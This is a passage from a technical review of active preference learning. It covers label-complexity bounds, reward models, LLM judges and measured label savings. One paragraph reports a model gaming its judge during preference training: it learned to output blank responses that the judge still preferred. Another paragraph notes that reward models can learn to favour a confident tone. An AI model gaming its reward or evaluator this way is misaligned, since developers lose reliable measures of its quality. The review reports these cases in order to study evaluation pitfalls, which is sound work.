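With several features, the learner also has to compare pairs that differ in different directions. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) proposes choosing pairs by the D-optimal criterion, which maximises the determinant of the total information matrix. Suppose 100 comparisons all have even odds, and each pair differs by one unit in just one of two features. If 90 pairs differ in the first feature, the determinant is 22.5 × 2.5, or about 56. With an equal split, it is about 156. Pairs with even odds and large differences in features are especially valuable,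 and they exist when an advantage in one feature offsets a disadvantage in another.

The learner can't work out the best design in advance, as it can in linear regression, because p depends on the unknown coefficients. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that one preliminary round is enough for models of this kind. The learner roughly estimates the coefficients from a small random sample, then uses the estimate to choose all the remaining queries at once. Further rounds can improve only lower-order terms.

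These calculations assume that the model describes the judge correctly. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that errors that cancel out in a random sample may not cancel out when comparisons are selected. For instance, a judge may overrate an elaborate style in some kinds of comparison and underrate it in others. If the most informative pairs come mainly from the first kind, the learned scores will favor that style too much, and further comparisons will make the learner more confident in them.

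## Do the bounds apply to a deep reward model trained on expert judgements?

A reward model predicts which of two responses an expert would prefer. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers usually train one for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They draw prompts at random, a language model writes two responses to each, and a person picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a score, and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly, while keeping its behaviour close to the original.

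### Four trillion or four thousand dimensions

The VC dimension of a large network makes the d/ε benchmark too high to use for planning a labelling budget. *Active Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) gives the VC dimension of a network of rectified linear units with W parameters in L layers as between about WL log(W/L) and WL log W. For 7 billion parameters in 32 layers, that is more than four trillion, so the benchmark for perfect labels exceeds 400 trillion at ε = 0.01. This is billions of times more than the roughly 62,000 comparisons that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) reports were used to fine-tune one 7-billion-parameter model, zephyr-7b-beta.

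Theorists therefore usually study a simpler model. Das and colleagues remove the last layer of a pre-trained language model and treat the rest as a fixed function that turns a prompt and response into d features. The learner only has to find the weights of a new last layer. Because the score is linear in the features, choosing between two responses amounts to applying a linear separator through the origin, and the class of such separators has VC dimension d. With 4,096 features, the VC dimension is about a billion times smaller than that of the whole network.

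In practice, developers often adjust the other layers too. The features then change during training, so a pair that looked informative at the start may turn out to be redundant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that methods based on optimal design often rely on a local approximation to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good this approximation is for deep networks.

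### Smoothness instead of a parameter count

Zhu and Nowak take another route. They assume that the probability q(x) of a positive label varies smoothly with x, and choose a network just large enough to approximate it. Their learner then requests a label only if the surviving networks disagree, as A² does. Suppose each example consists of D numbers, q(x) has β bounded derivatives, and the labels have Tsybakov noise with exponent α. The learner then needs on the order of

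(1/ε)^((1−α)(2+D/β))

labels, multiplied by the disagreement coefficient and logarithmic factors. A passive learner needs more by a factor of (1/ε)^α, the same ratio as for smooth boundaries.

With α = 1/2, β = 2, ε = 0.01 and a bounded disagreement coefficient, the active learner needs about 10,000 labels for D = 4 inputs and the passive learner needs 100,000. For D = 20, the numbers are 10^12 and 10^13. Selection still reduces the number of labels by a factor of ten, but experts could not provide that many in either case. The active learner needs far fewer labels if q(x) belongs to a class of functions that suits networks with one hidden layer. The exponent then stays below 4(1 − α) for any D, and the active learner needs about 5,500 labels for D = 20.

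Zhu and Nowak note that even their best rates for ordinary prediction don't match practice, where networks often become fairly accurate after a few labels. They offer abstention as an explanation. Abstention limits the growth in labels to a power of log(1/ε), as it does for simpler classes, but the number of labels can rise very quickly as γ, the discount for abstaining instead of guessing, shrinks. They prove that some problems require at least γ^(−cD) labels, for some constant c > 0, even if a single rectified linear unit determines q(x). If c were 1, the bound for γ = 0.1 and D = 20 would be 10^20 labels.

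These guarantees also assume that the smoothness and noise level are known in advance, and little is known about the disagreement coefficient of neural networks. *Neural Active Learning with Performance Guarantees* (2021) gives an efficient method that doesn't fix the function class in advance, but fast rates still depend on low noise.

### Why experts and the model disagree

Suppose the best available weights contradict 25% of the experts' choices, so ν = 0.25. In the agnostic setting, selection can reduce the number of labels by at most a factor of about 1/ν once the target is strict enough, which is four here and 20 if ν = 0.05. The table shows the worst case for a last layer with 4,096 features, leaving out constants, logarithms and δ:

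| ν | ε | Passive labels | Lower bound for active learning | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.5 million | 410,000 | 6-fold |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 209 million | 10 million | 20-fold |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 11 million | 2.6 million | 4-fold |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 1 billion | 256 million | 4-fold |

In the top row, finding rare exceptions takes more labels than telling nearly equal rules apart, so the saving is less than 20. If the comparisons are spread evenly enough to contain no such exceptions, the saving can come closer to 20. When ε is well above ν, the ceiling doesn't apply, and the savings may be exponential.

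The ceiling also assumes the worst about why the model and the experts disagree. At least three situations produce ν = 0.25:

- **Random slips.** Experts pick the wrong response a quarter of the time on every pair, independently of one another. This is Massart noise, which can leave large savings possible.
- **Ties.** Experts agree on half of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. The learner loses nothing by guessing on exact ties. If one response is slightly better, a wrong guess costs little in quality, though many such guesses can add up to a noticeable excess error.
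- **Missing features.** Experts always agree, but the model can't represent their reasons. For instance, lawyers may reject an answer because it cites an overruled case, while no feature records whether a case still stands. The 1/ν ceiling can then apply in full.

Developers can begin to tell random slips, ties and missing features apart by showing the same pairs to two experts. The experts would agree on 62.5% of pairs with random slips, 75% with ties and 100% with missing features. More careful experts would help only with the slips. A larger network or better features could supply what the model is missing, which would lower ν and so increase the maximum number of labels that selection can save.

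Experts also differ in reliability. The 2026 review describes a common extension of the Bradley–Terry model that multiplies the score gap by a number specific to each annotator. With a gap of 1, an annotator with a multiplier of 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with a multiplier of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. When two responses have nearly equal scores, an answer from the more reliable annotator provides about 16 times as much information. The choice of annotator can therefore matter as much as the choice of pair, and the review cites a method that selects both by the D-optimal criterion.

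A reward model that has to work well in several specialties faces a lower ceiling. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, study a learner that is judged by its worst error across k distributions, which might be questions about medicine, law and so on. Their bound for active learning is, up to logarithmic factors,

θ(d + k)(log(1/ε) + ν²/ε²) + kν/ε²,

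where θ is now the largest disagreement coefficient among the k distributions. They prove that a learner that has to return a rule from the class can't avoid the last term. With a single distribution, the learner only has to know which of two rules is better, so it can ignore examples on which they agree. With several, it also has to know in which specialty a rule does worst, and mistakes that all the rules share affect the answer. For d = 100, k = 20, ν = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and θ = 1, leaving out logarithms, the last term adds 10,000 labels to the 3,000 from the rest of the bound. Passive learning needs about 72,000, so the saving is less than sixfold.

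### What active preference learning can guarantee

A reward model's scores are real numbers, so the limits for regression apply, and halving the typical error eventually takes about four times as many comparisons. Choosing which comparisons experts judge can still prevent the model from missing a feature that matters only for a few prompts.

Das and colleagues show this with two features and many prompts, say 100,000. The two responses to each prompt differ only in the first feature, except for one prompt where they differ mainly in the second. A learner that compares responses to 1,000 random prompts misses the exceptional one 99% of the time. It then puts all the weight on the first feature, which in this construction makes it choose the wrong response to the exceptional prompt. An active learner would soon request a comparison for that prompt, because the other prompts give no information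 about the second feature.

The failure looks serious because Das and colleagues measure a reward model by its loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over all prompts, the mistake affects one case in 100,000. Their active method, which always compares the pair whose score gap is most uncertain, has a worst-prompt loss after T comparisons of order

d√(κ/T),

leaving out logarithms and the size of the weights. Here κ measures how one-sided a comparison can be. It is 4 at even odds and about 100 if one response can win 99% of the time. With κ = 100 and d = 50, bringing the bound down to half a point of score takes a million comparisons. In the 100,000-prompt example, κ is about ten billion, so the bound is larger than any possible loss and doesn't guarantee that the active method does better.

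Ji and colleagues study an algorithm that receives a stream of prompts and requests a comparison only if the difference between the two responses' features points in a direction about which earlier comparisons give little information. If the best response to every prompt scores at least Δ points higher than every worse one, the algorithm needs about d²/Δ² comparisons, however long the stream is. For d = 50 and Δ = 0.5, that is 10,000. For d = 4,096 and Δ = 0.1, it is 1.7 billion. The condition is hard to meet, because millions of prompts will almost certainly include some whose top two responses are nearly equal.

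Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a learner should reduce uncertainty about which response is better, rather than reduce it equally everywhere. If the score gap between two responses is known to lie between 0.5 and 2.5, the better response is clear, even though the range is wide. A range of −0.1 to 0.3 is narrower, but it includes zero, so either response could be better. Their simpler method always queries the pair whose range would have to shrink most to exclude zero.

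They compare this with a method that looks only at the width of the range, using d pairs that each depend on a different feature. The score gap is 1 for every pair except one, where it is ε. The width-based method needs about d/ε² comparisons to order every pair correctly, and theirs needs about d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 comparisons against 200. About half of the 200 are used on the pair with the small gap, in which the better response wins only 52.5% of the time. Ordering that pair correctly raises the score of the chosen response by at most 0.1, so a developer who cares about response quality might prefer to leave it undecided.

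Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate method whose label complexity depends on the actual gaps. The leading term of this label complexity matches a lower bound up to logarithmic factors and a constant that grows as the comparisons become more one-sided. The method repeats all its selected queries at the end because the confidence ranges used in the proof are valid only for queries fixed before the answers came in.

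All three papers assume that the true scores are a linear function of known features, although Das and colleagues extend their analysis to some richer function classes. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, 2026) drops this assumption and shows that learning from preferences can be as efficient as observing the rewards directly. Its bound depends on a version of the eluder dimension, so it is useful only for classes where that dimension is small.

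### Are worst-case bounds relevant to deep models?

One view is that the bounds do not apply to a deep reward model. The upper bounds overestimate the labels needed by many orders of magnitude, and the lower bounds concern distributions that a developer may never encounter. Pre-training has already arranged the features so that a few directions explain most human choices. If the theory fails to predict how many labels a network needs under passive learning, there is little reason to trust its predictions for active learning.

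The opposing view is that a lower bound for a simple class also applies to a richer one. If a network can change its score for one narrow kind of prompt without changing its scores for the others, then those kinds of prompt form a star, and a learner that must find any such change has to check them one by one. The coin-flip argument requires only two rules that disagree on some of the examples, and neither argument depends on the VC dimension.

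The two views are compatible, because a worst-case bound doesn't predict how many labels a particular dataset requires. The coin-flip argument can still help estimate the labels needed for a specific decision, such as choosing between two trained reward models. Suppose the models disagree on 10% of comparisons, and one is better by a single percentage point overall. Experts then side with the better model on 55% of the disputed pairs. Identifying that model with 95% confidence takes about 270 labels of disputed pairs or 2,700 labels of random ones. This holds for networks of any size, and selecting among the disputed pairs doesn't reduce the number of labels if the pairs all look alike. How much the star argument matters in practice depends on whether anything other than a label indicates where the exceptions are.

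### Finding a fault that occurs once in 10,000 responses

Suppose a language model gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 responses, and only an expert can recognise it. If nothing distinguishes these responses in advance, an expert has to check 10,000 on average to find the first, and about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A cheap score can change this. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study programs that generate many candidate answers, rank them by score and send the most promising to an expensive check. They look for correct answers, but the same calculation works for faults. Suppose that generating and scoring a response costs a, an expert check costs b, and the expert checks only responses above some threshold score. If a fraction q of responses are above the threshold and a fraction p are both above it and faulty,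 finding one fault costs on average

(a + bq)/p.

The table assumes that an expert check costs 1, a score costs 0.001, and the expert checks the 1% of responses with the most suspicious scores:

| Share of all faults in the top 1% | Responses scored | Expert checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12,500 | 125 | 137.5 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 1% (uninformative score) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

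If a searcher knows how likely a fault is at every score, the best strategy is to check every response whose chance of being faulty exceeds some cut-off, and no others. In the top row, the cut-off is about 0.7%. For searchers who don't know these probabilities, Dughmi and colleagues give a method that gradually increases both the number of responses generated and the number of top-ranked ones checked. Its expected cost is at most 154 times the optimum, provided that a more suspicious score never means a lower chance of a fault. For the top row, that limit is higher than the expected cost of checking at random, but in trials on mathematics and coding the method cost only three to four times as much as the best budget chosen in hindsight.

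Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Dughmi and colleagues define a centred star number, which is the star number when the rule at the centre labels everything 0. If this number is infinite, any search method can be forced to pay at least b/(4a) times what a searcher who knew where to look would pay, which is 250 times at the prices in the table.

A reward model's score may not help find the faults that matter most. If the model overrates a type of harmful response, checking the lowest-scored responses first will leave that type until last. The developer then needs a different signal, such as a second model trained on other data or reports from users. The method also stops only when it finds a fault, so it can't show that there are none, which still takes about 30,000 random checks.

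### When another model does the judging

Developers also save expert labels by letting a language model judge responses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists systematic errors in such judges, including sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and to the order of the responses. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that these errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 84% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key. A model that makes exactly the same mistakes scores 100%, one that corrects half of them scores 92%, and one that makes no mistakes scores 84%.

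Expert labels can remove this bias. Suppose experts check n random outputs, while the judge marks those and a practically unlimited number of others. The evaluator starts with the success rate that the experts found. If the judge marked the n outputs more generously than it marks outputs in general, the sample was probably easier than average, and the evaluator adjusts the estimate downwards. With the best possible adjustment, the variance of the estimate falls from V/n to

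V(1 − ρ²)/n,

where V is the variance of a single expert verdict and ρ is the correlation between the expert's and the judge's verdicts. The judge is therefore worth as much as multiplying the number of expert labels by 1/(1 − ρ²). Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better when both the expert and the judge verdicts come from random samples.

If the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, this factor can't exceed two. Let f be the fraction of outputs on which the model fails. The judge flags a fraction g of all outputs as failures, and a fraction p of those flags are correct. It therefore misses failures on a fraction f − pg of all outputs and raises false alarms on a fraction (1 − p)g. Because the judge is no more accurate than the model, these two fractions add up to at least f, so (1 − p)g is at least pg and p is at most 1/2.

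The squared correlation is

ρ² = g(p − f)² / ((1 − g)f(1 − f)).

The judge can't catch more failures than there are, so pg is at most f. If flagged outputs fail more often than average, it follows that g/(1 − g) is at most f/(p − f), and therefore

ρ² ≤ (p − f)/(1 − f) ≤ (1/2 − f)/(1 − f).

This gives 1/(1 − ρ²) ≤ 2(1 − f), which is less than two. Dorner and colleagues' theorem also covers judges whose flagged outputs fail less often than average, as long as the judge is right at least half the time.

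For a model that fails 10% of the time, the limit is a factor of 1.8. A judge reaches it by flagging every failure and an equal number of good outputs. The 80% of outputs it leaves unflagged are then all good, and each flagged output is equally likely to be good or a failure. With 1,000 expert labels, the standard error of the estimated failure rate falls from 0.95 to 0.71 percentage points, as it would with 1,800 labels and no judge.

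A more accurate judge can save more labels. The limit rises to a factor of four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, and to 20 if it makes a tenth as many. Such accuracy is realistic where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The limit is tightest for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. The same limit applies to crowdworkers who stand in for experts.

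The limit also assumes that the experts label a random sample. In the example, an evaluator who knew that the judge misses no failures could have the experts label only flagged outputs, and would need a ninth as many labels as without a judge. But if 1% of the unflagged outputs are failures, even the best split of labels between flagged and unflagged outputs reduces the number of labels by less than a factor of three. The evaluator also has to use some expert labels to measure how many failures the judge misses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds the judge's rates of correct and false positives into the estimate. This could save further labels if those rates are already known, but they can differ between evaluated models.

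### Errors that the experts share

Every bound in this section measures error against the experts' verdicts. Suppose a confident tone sways all the experts and reverses their choice in 3% of comparisons. A learner whose hypothesis class can express this mistake will copy it, and the mistake will score as correct when the learner is tested on more verdicts from the same experts.

The harm from such errors depends on how they align with the features, as *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* explains for model judges. Errors that always favour confident responses increase the reward model's weight on confidence, and training the language model on the resulting scores then rewards a confident tone. Choosing different pairs for the same experts can change the size of this distortion, but the learner still can't identify which choices were wrong without information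 the experts didn't have, such as whether the advice worked when someone followed it.

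## What savings have been measured with modern models?

The cleanest test of selection compares training on selected examples with training on random ones, using the same model, training method and label source. Few of the headline savings reported in 2025 and 2026 come from such a test. In the tests that researchers have run, selection ranged from clearly worse than random sampling to matching its score with a sixth of the labels or fewer.

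### Choosing which responses to compare

The largest claimed saving comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters on 200,000 prompts. A reward model, built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, simulated the human labeler. For each prompt, the Gemma model wrote sixteen responses. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicted which response in each pair would be preferred, and the learner requested a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a prompt asking whether a comment is positive or negative, for example, the learner would request a label for "positive" versus "neutral" rather than "positive" versus "positive sentiment".

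With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched a standard one that used 200,000, a saving of more than tenfold. But the two methods also train differently. The standard method collects every response from the original model before training, whereas the new one updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. Asghari and colleagues also ran a version that updates continuously but compares two of the sixteen responses at random, so the gap between that version and the full method is roughly what selection contributes. They plot the gap without giving a number, and describe the gains from both continuous training and selection as enormous. They put the savings in earlier work on active preference learning at two- to fivefold.

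*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for selecting pairs of responses to label, keeping everything else fixed. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open-weight models wrote responses, a rule picked two of them, and a large language model judged which was better. An 8-billion-parameter model was trained on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favour the preferred responses without a separate reward model. With the two best rules, training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results on four benchmarks than training on 60,000 random pairs.

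Both of these rules look for pairs in which one response is probably much better than the other. Rules that look for uncertainty or for the best responses did worse than random sampling:

| How the rule picks a pair | Gain on four benchmarks after DPO | Gain of a reward model on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses that may each be the best (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
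| Large likely gap in quality (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest possible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always a small and a large Qwen model, no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first column of gains and below 0.02 in the second as noise. By that standard, InfoMax, which resembles the method that Das and colleagues analyse, had no detectable benefit even for training a reward model. The savings were also much smaller for reward models in general, where matching the full unselected dataset took about 40,000 selected pairs, a saving of about a third.

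The method in the last row assumes that a large model's response is better than a small one's. It required no labels and gave DPO its highest average score, mostly because of one benchmark. DPO evidently benefits from a clear contrast between good and bad responses, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned more about what the judge prefers.

Selecting pairs with large predicted reward gaps can also do worse than choosing pairs at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that first picks the prompts on which the model is least certain, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. The experiments used DPO with responses from the current version of the model, four models of up to 7 billion parameters, several automated judges and three runs per setting. With GPT-5 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model trained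 on random pairs beat its starting version 54.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for one trained on the same number of selected pairs. With GPT-5-mini as the judge and a smaller model, the win rates in a harmlessness test were 85% for random pairs and 66% for selected pairs.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs are hard to improve on because responses from the current model are already informative. The source of the responses may also explain the contrast with Melikidze and colleagues, who used 30 models that differed greatly in ability, so the gaps between responses were much larger. Selection did prevent some failures. In the harmlessness test, training on random pairs lowered the smallest Gemma model's benchmark accuracy by about 10 points on average with two of the judges, apparently because some runs collapsed, while training on selected pairs barely lowered it. But in the instruction-following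 test, a Llama model trained on selected pairs lost 9 points with one of the same judges.

The benefit of active queries also depends on how the learner estimates its uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares active and random queries using five estimation methods. Active queries did better than random ones with three of the methods, but not with the paper's own method or with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to see how much its predictions change.

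### Hate speech and misleading advertisements

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) tested active learning with human labels on the task of detecting hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. The learner started with 30 labelled comments and selected 50 more for labelling in each of ten rounds, for a total of 530. Hakimi and colleagues tried four selection rules with four language models and ten runs each, and found no reliable advantage over random sampling.

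The learner may have had little left to gain because another language model had already filtered the 277,902 comments down to the 25,974 that concerned immigration, for about $6. GPT-5.2 labeled 22% of the remaining comments as hostile, which is only 2% of the original collection. A random sample of 530 would contain about 115 hostile comments after filtering, compared with about 11 before it.

Replacing the human annotators with GPT-5.2 saved more. It labelled the whole filtered pool for $28, and classifiers trained on its labels did better than those trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. This worked only when GPT-5.2 was given the same two questions as the human annotators, first whether a comment was about immigrants or immigration and then whether it was hostile. Hakimi and colleagues still evaluated every classifier against human labels.

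Google reports a far larger reduction for detecting advertisements that break its content policies. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a method in which a language model first labels a large collection of advertisements, for instance as clickbait or benign. The method then groups similar advertisements and sends experts pairs that are nearly alike but have different labels. The model trains on some of the experts' answers, and the process repeats.

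Krause and Chang compared 250 to 450 of these expert labels with about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers. They measured agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Model and task | 100,000 crowd labels | 250–450 selected expert labels | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
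| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The reduction in these experiments is 220- to 400-fold. The 10,000-fold figure in the title refers to larger production systems, for which Krause and Chang give no details. The experiments can't show how much of the reduction comes from selection, because the labels also got better and the mix of examples changed. The crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. About 5% of the crowd-labelled examples were violations, compared with about 40% of the selected ones.

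Krause and Chang don't report a run with randomly chosen expert labels, which would have separated these effects, but a rough calculation suggests that selection contributed a lot. The easier task had 400 training examples, of which 40%, or 160, were violations. Fewer than 1% of advertisements in normal traffic are clickbait, so finding 160 at random would take more than 16,000 expert labels, more than 40 times as many.

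### Dividing the work between people and models

Selection can also determine which items a person labels and which a model labels. HyPAC (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an uncertainty score with two cut-offs. A fast model labels the items with the lowest scores, a slower reasoning model labels those in the middle, and a person labels the rest. The method checks a sample of labels and picks the cheapest cut-offs that keep the error rate, with high confidence, below a chosen limit. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, HyPAC reduced costs by 79% while keeping the error below 5%.

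That is a 4.7-fold saving over having a person label everything, with the benchmark's answer key used in place of a person's labels. A comparison with random allocation would show how much the uncertainty score contributes. Suppose a model mislabels 20% of items, people are always right, and the final error rate can be at most 5%. People would have to check 75% of items if they chose them at random, but only 15% if they could check just the items the model got wrong. Perfect selection thus reduces checking by a factor of five in this example, and in general by at most a factor of 1/e, where e is the model's error rate.

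In *ACT as Human* (2025), a critic model flags labels that are likely to be wrong and sends them to people. The paper calls the human budget ideal if it equals the share of labels that are wrong. When GPT-4o criticised its own labels, it missed some mistakes, so on all six datasets this budget left a gap in the accuracy of models trained on the resulting labels. Adding a reserve of 10% nearly closed the gap on four datasets and reduced it on the other two.

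An expert's answer may also be more useful if it changes the labelling instructions instead of a single label. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) sends experts the items on which several models disagree, then has a language model use their feedback to revise the labelling guide. The revised guide worked better than one experts wrote by hand. Asking experts to edit or check the revisions directly seemed a poorer use of their time.

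### Older doubts about deep networks

Hakimi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that gains from active learning are unreliable, including a 2019 study by Lowell and colleagues. They also cite studies that trace many failures to the composition of the pool, including a 2021 study by Karamcheti and colleagues. Outliers in the pool can attract queries. For example, if some questions about photographs can't be answered from the photographs, a model stays uncertain about them however many labels it sees, so a learner that always picks the most uncertain example keeps choosing such questions. *Bad Students Make Great Teachers* (Evans, Pathak and colleagues, 2023) states that nobody had yet shown that a single selection method works across models and tasks, scales to large datasets and saves computation after counting the computation used for selection.

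*A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi, 2026) explains some of the disagreement by finding that the best rule for choosing examples depends on how many labels the learner already has. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, choosing typical examples worked best up to about 5,000 labels, by about two percentage points. Spreading the choices widely worked better between about 5,000 and 25,000 labels, and uncertainty sampling worked best after that. A study that tests uncertainty sampling with a few hundred labels may therefore miss a benefit that would appear with more. With better pre-trained features, these changes happen at fewer labels.

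Labels usually stay in use after the model they were collected for is replaced, so another old worry is that examples selected for one model may not suit the next. The evidence is still mixed. Melikidze and colleagues used one reward model to choose pairs and trained separate models on them, and the two best selection rules kept their advantage under two alternatives to DPO. But *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports markedly different results for two language models that were each trained on the same three sets of preference data, and concludes that different models need different data. It also notes that selection methods tend to perform more similarly on larger models and on very noisy data.

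### How a comparison can mislead

**Simulated labellers.** Asghari and colleagues' simulator makes random choices with probabilities that exactly follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learner also assumes. Human choices are less regular. In the TikTok study, an expert agreed with the majority of annotators on 88% of a sample of comments, and on 96% of those where the annotators were unanimous. Disagreement was thus concentrated on borderline comments, which many active learners prefer to query. Replacing a simulator with people may therefore degrade actively selected labels more than random ones.

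It's also risky to use the same judge for training and testing. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, a model learned to give empty responses. By the end, all sixteen sampled responses were blank, yet the judge still preferred the model to the starting model more than 70% of the time.

Offline training, crowdworkers and full human labelling are weak baselines for active learning. Comparing against them is reasonable for a developer who would otherwise use them, but it doesn't isolate the savings from selecting which examples to label. The comparison should also include the time selection takes. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, a cycle of querying and training took 181 seconds with selection and 9 seconds without it. That difference hardly matters if an expert spends half an hour on each label, but it matters a great deal if the labeller is another model.

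Reported savings usually leave out the labels used for validation. The TikTok study used 180 comments to decide when to stop training. At least three people labelled each one, giving about 650 judgements in all, more than the 530 labels used for training. Krause and Chang used 150 to 250 expert-labelled examples for evaluation, on top of those for training. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (Jukić, 2025) offers a way to stop training without a labelled validation set. Reported savings can also leave out labels that a system needs before launch. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which describes a system that divides e-commerce labelling between models and people, uses a full set of labelled training data and states that it does not test whether fewer labels would be enough.

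Jukić also combines active learning with fine-tuning methods that change only a small part of the model. These methods beat ordinary fine-tuning on small datasets even without active learning, so measuring what selection adds requires a comparison with the same method trained on random examples.

Examples chosen for training are not representative, so testing a model on them can't show how it will perform in use. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of clickbait and wrongly flags 10% of benign advertisements. If 40% of the test examples are clickbait, 84% of its flags are correct, but in traffic with 1% clickbait, only 7% are correct. Krause and Chang tested all their models on examples that their own method had selected, which may also have favoured the models trained on similar examples.

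### Constant, polynomial or exponential?

| Study | Selected labels | Baseline | Saving | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | under 20,000 | 200,000, offline training | over 10-fold | continuous training |
| Melikidze and colleagues, DPO | 5,000–10,000 | 60,000 random | at least 6- to 12-fold | nothing |
| Melikidze and colleagues, reward model | 40,000 | about 60,000 unselected | 1.5-fold | nothing |
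| Oh and colleagues | equal budgets | random | none | nothing |
| Hakimi and colleagues | up to 530 | up to 530 random | none reliable | nothing |
| Krause and Chang | 250–450 | 100,000 from crowdworkers | 220- to 400-fold | label quality, class balance |
| Zeng and colleagues | not stated | a person labels everything | 4.7-fold in cost | models label the rest |

Most of the controlled results look like small constant-factor savings, of the same order as the agnostic ceiling of about 1/ν when ν is around 0.1. But a single ratio can't show which regime applies. That requires measuring the ratio at several levels of performance, since only a constant saving stays the same as the target becomes stricter.

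Asghari and colleagues fit curves in which the rate of losing to the original model falls as a power of the number of labels. They project that one million selected choices would match one billion under offline training, a 1,000-fold saving. Going from 20,000 to one million selected choices would then give the same improvement as going from 200,000 to one billion offline. This is a polynomial saving, in which the number of labels needed offline grows roughly as the number needed with active selection raised to the power 2.2. Theory gives the same power under Tsybakov noise with α of about 0.7. The comparison is loose because the curves measure win rate rather than excess error, and because part of the gain comes from continuous training. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels in the experiment.

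None of these experiments shows an exponential saving. Krause and Chang used as few labels as one would expect with such a saving, but their models stopped improving after five or six rounds, well short of the agreement among experts. The selected expert labels improved the larger model a good deal but not the smaller one, so the plateau was probably due at least partly to what the models could represent.
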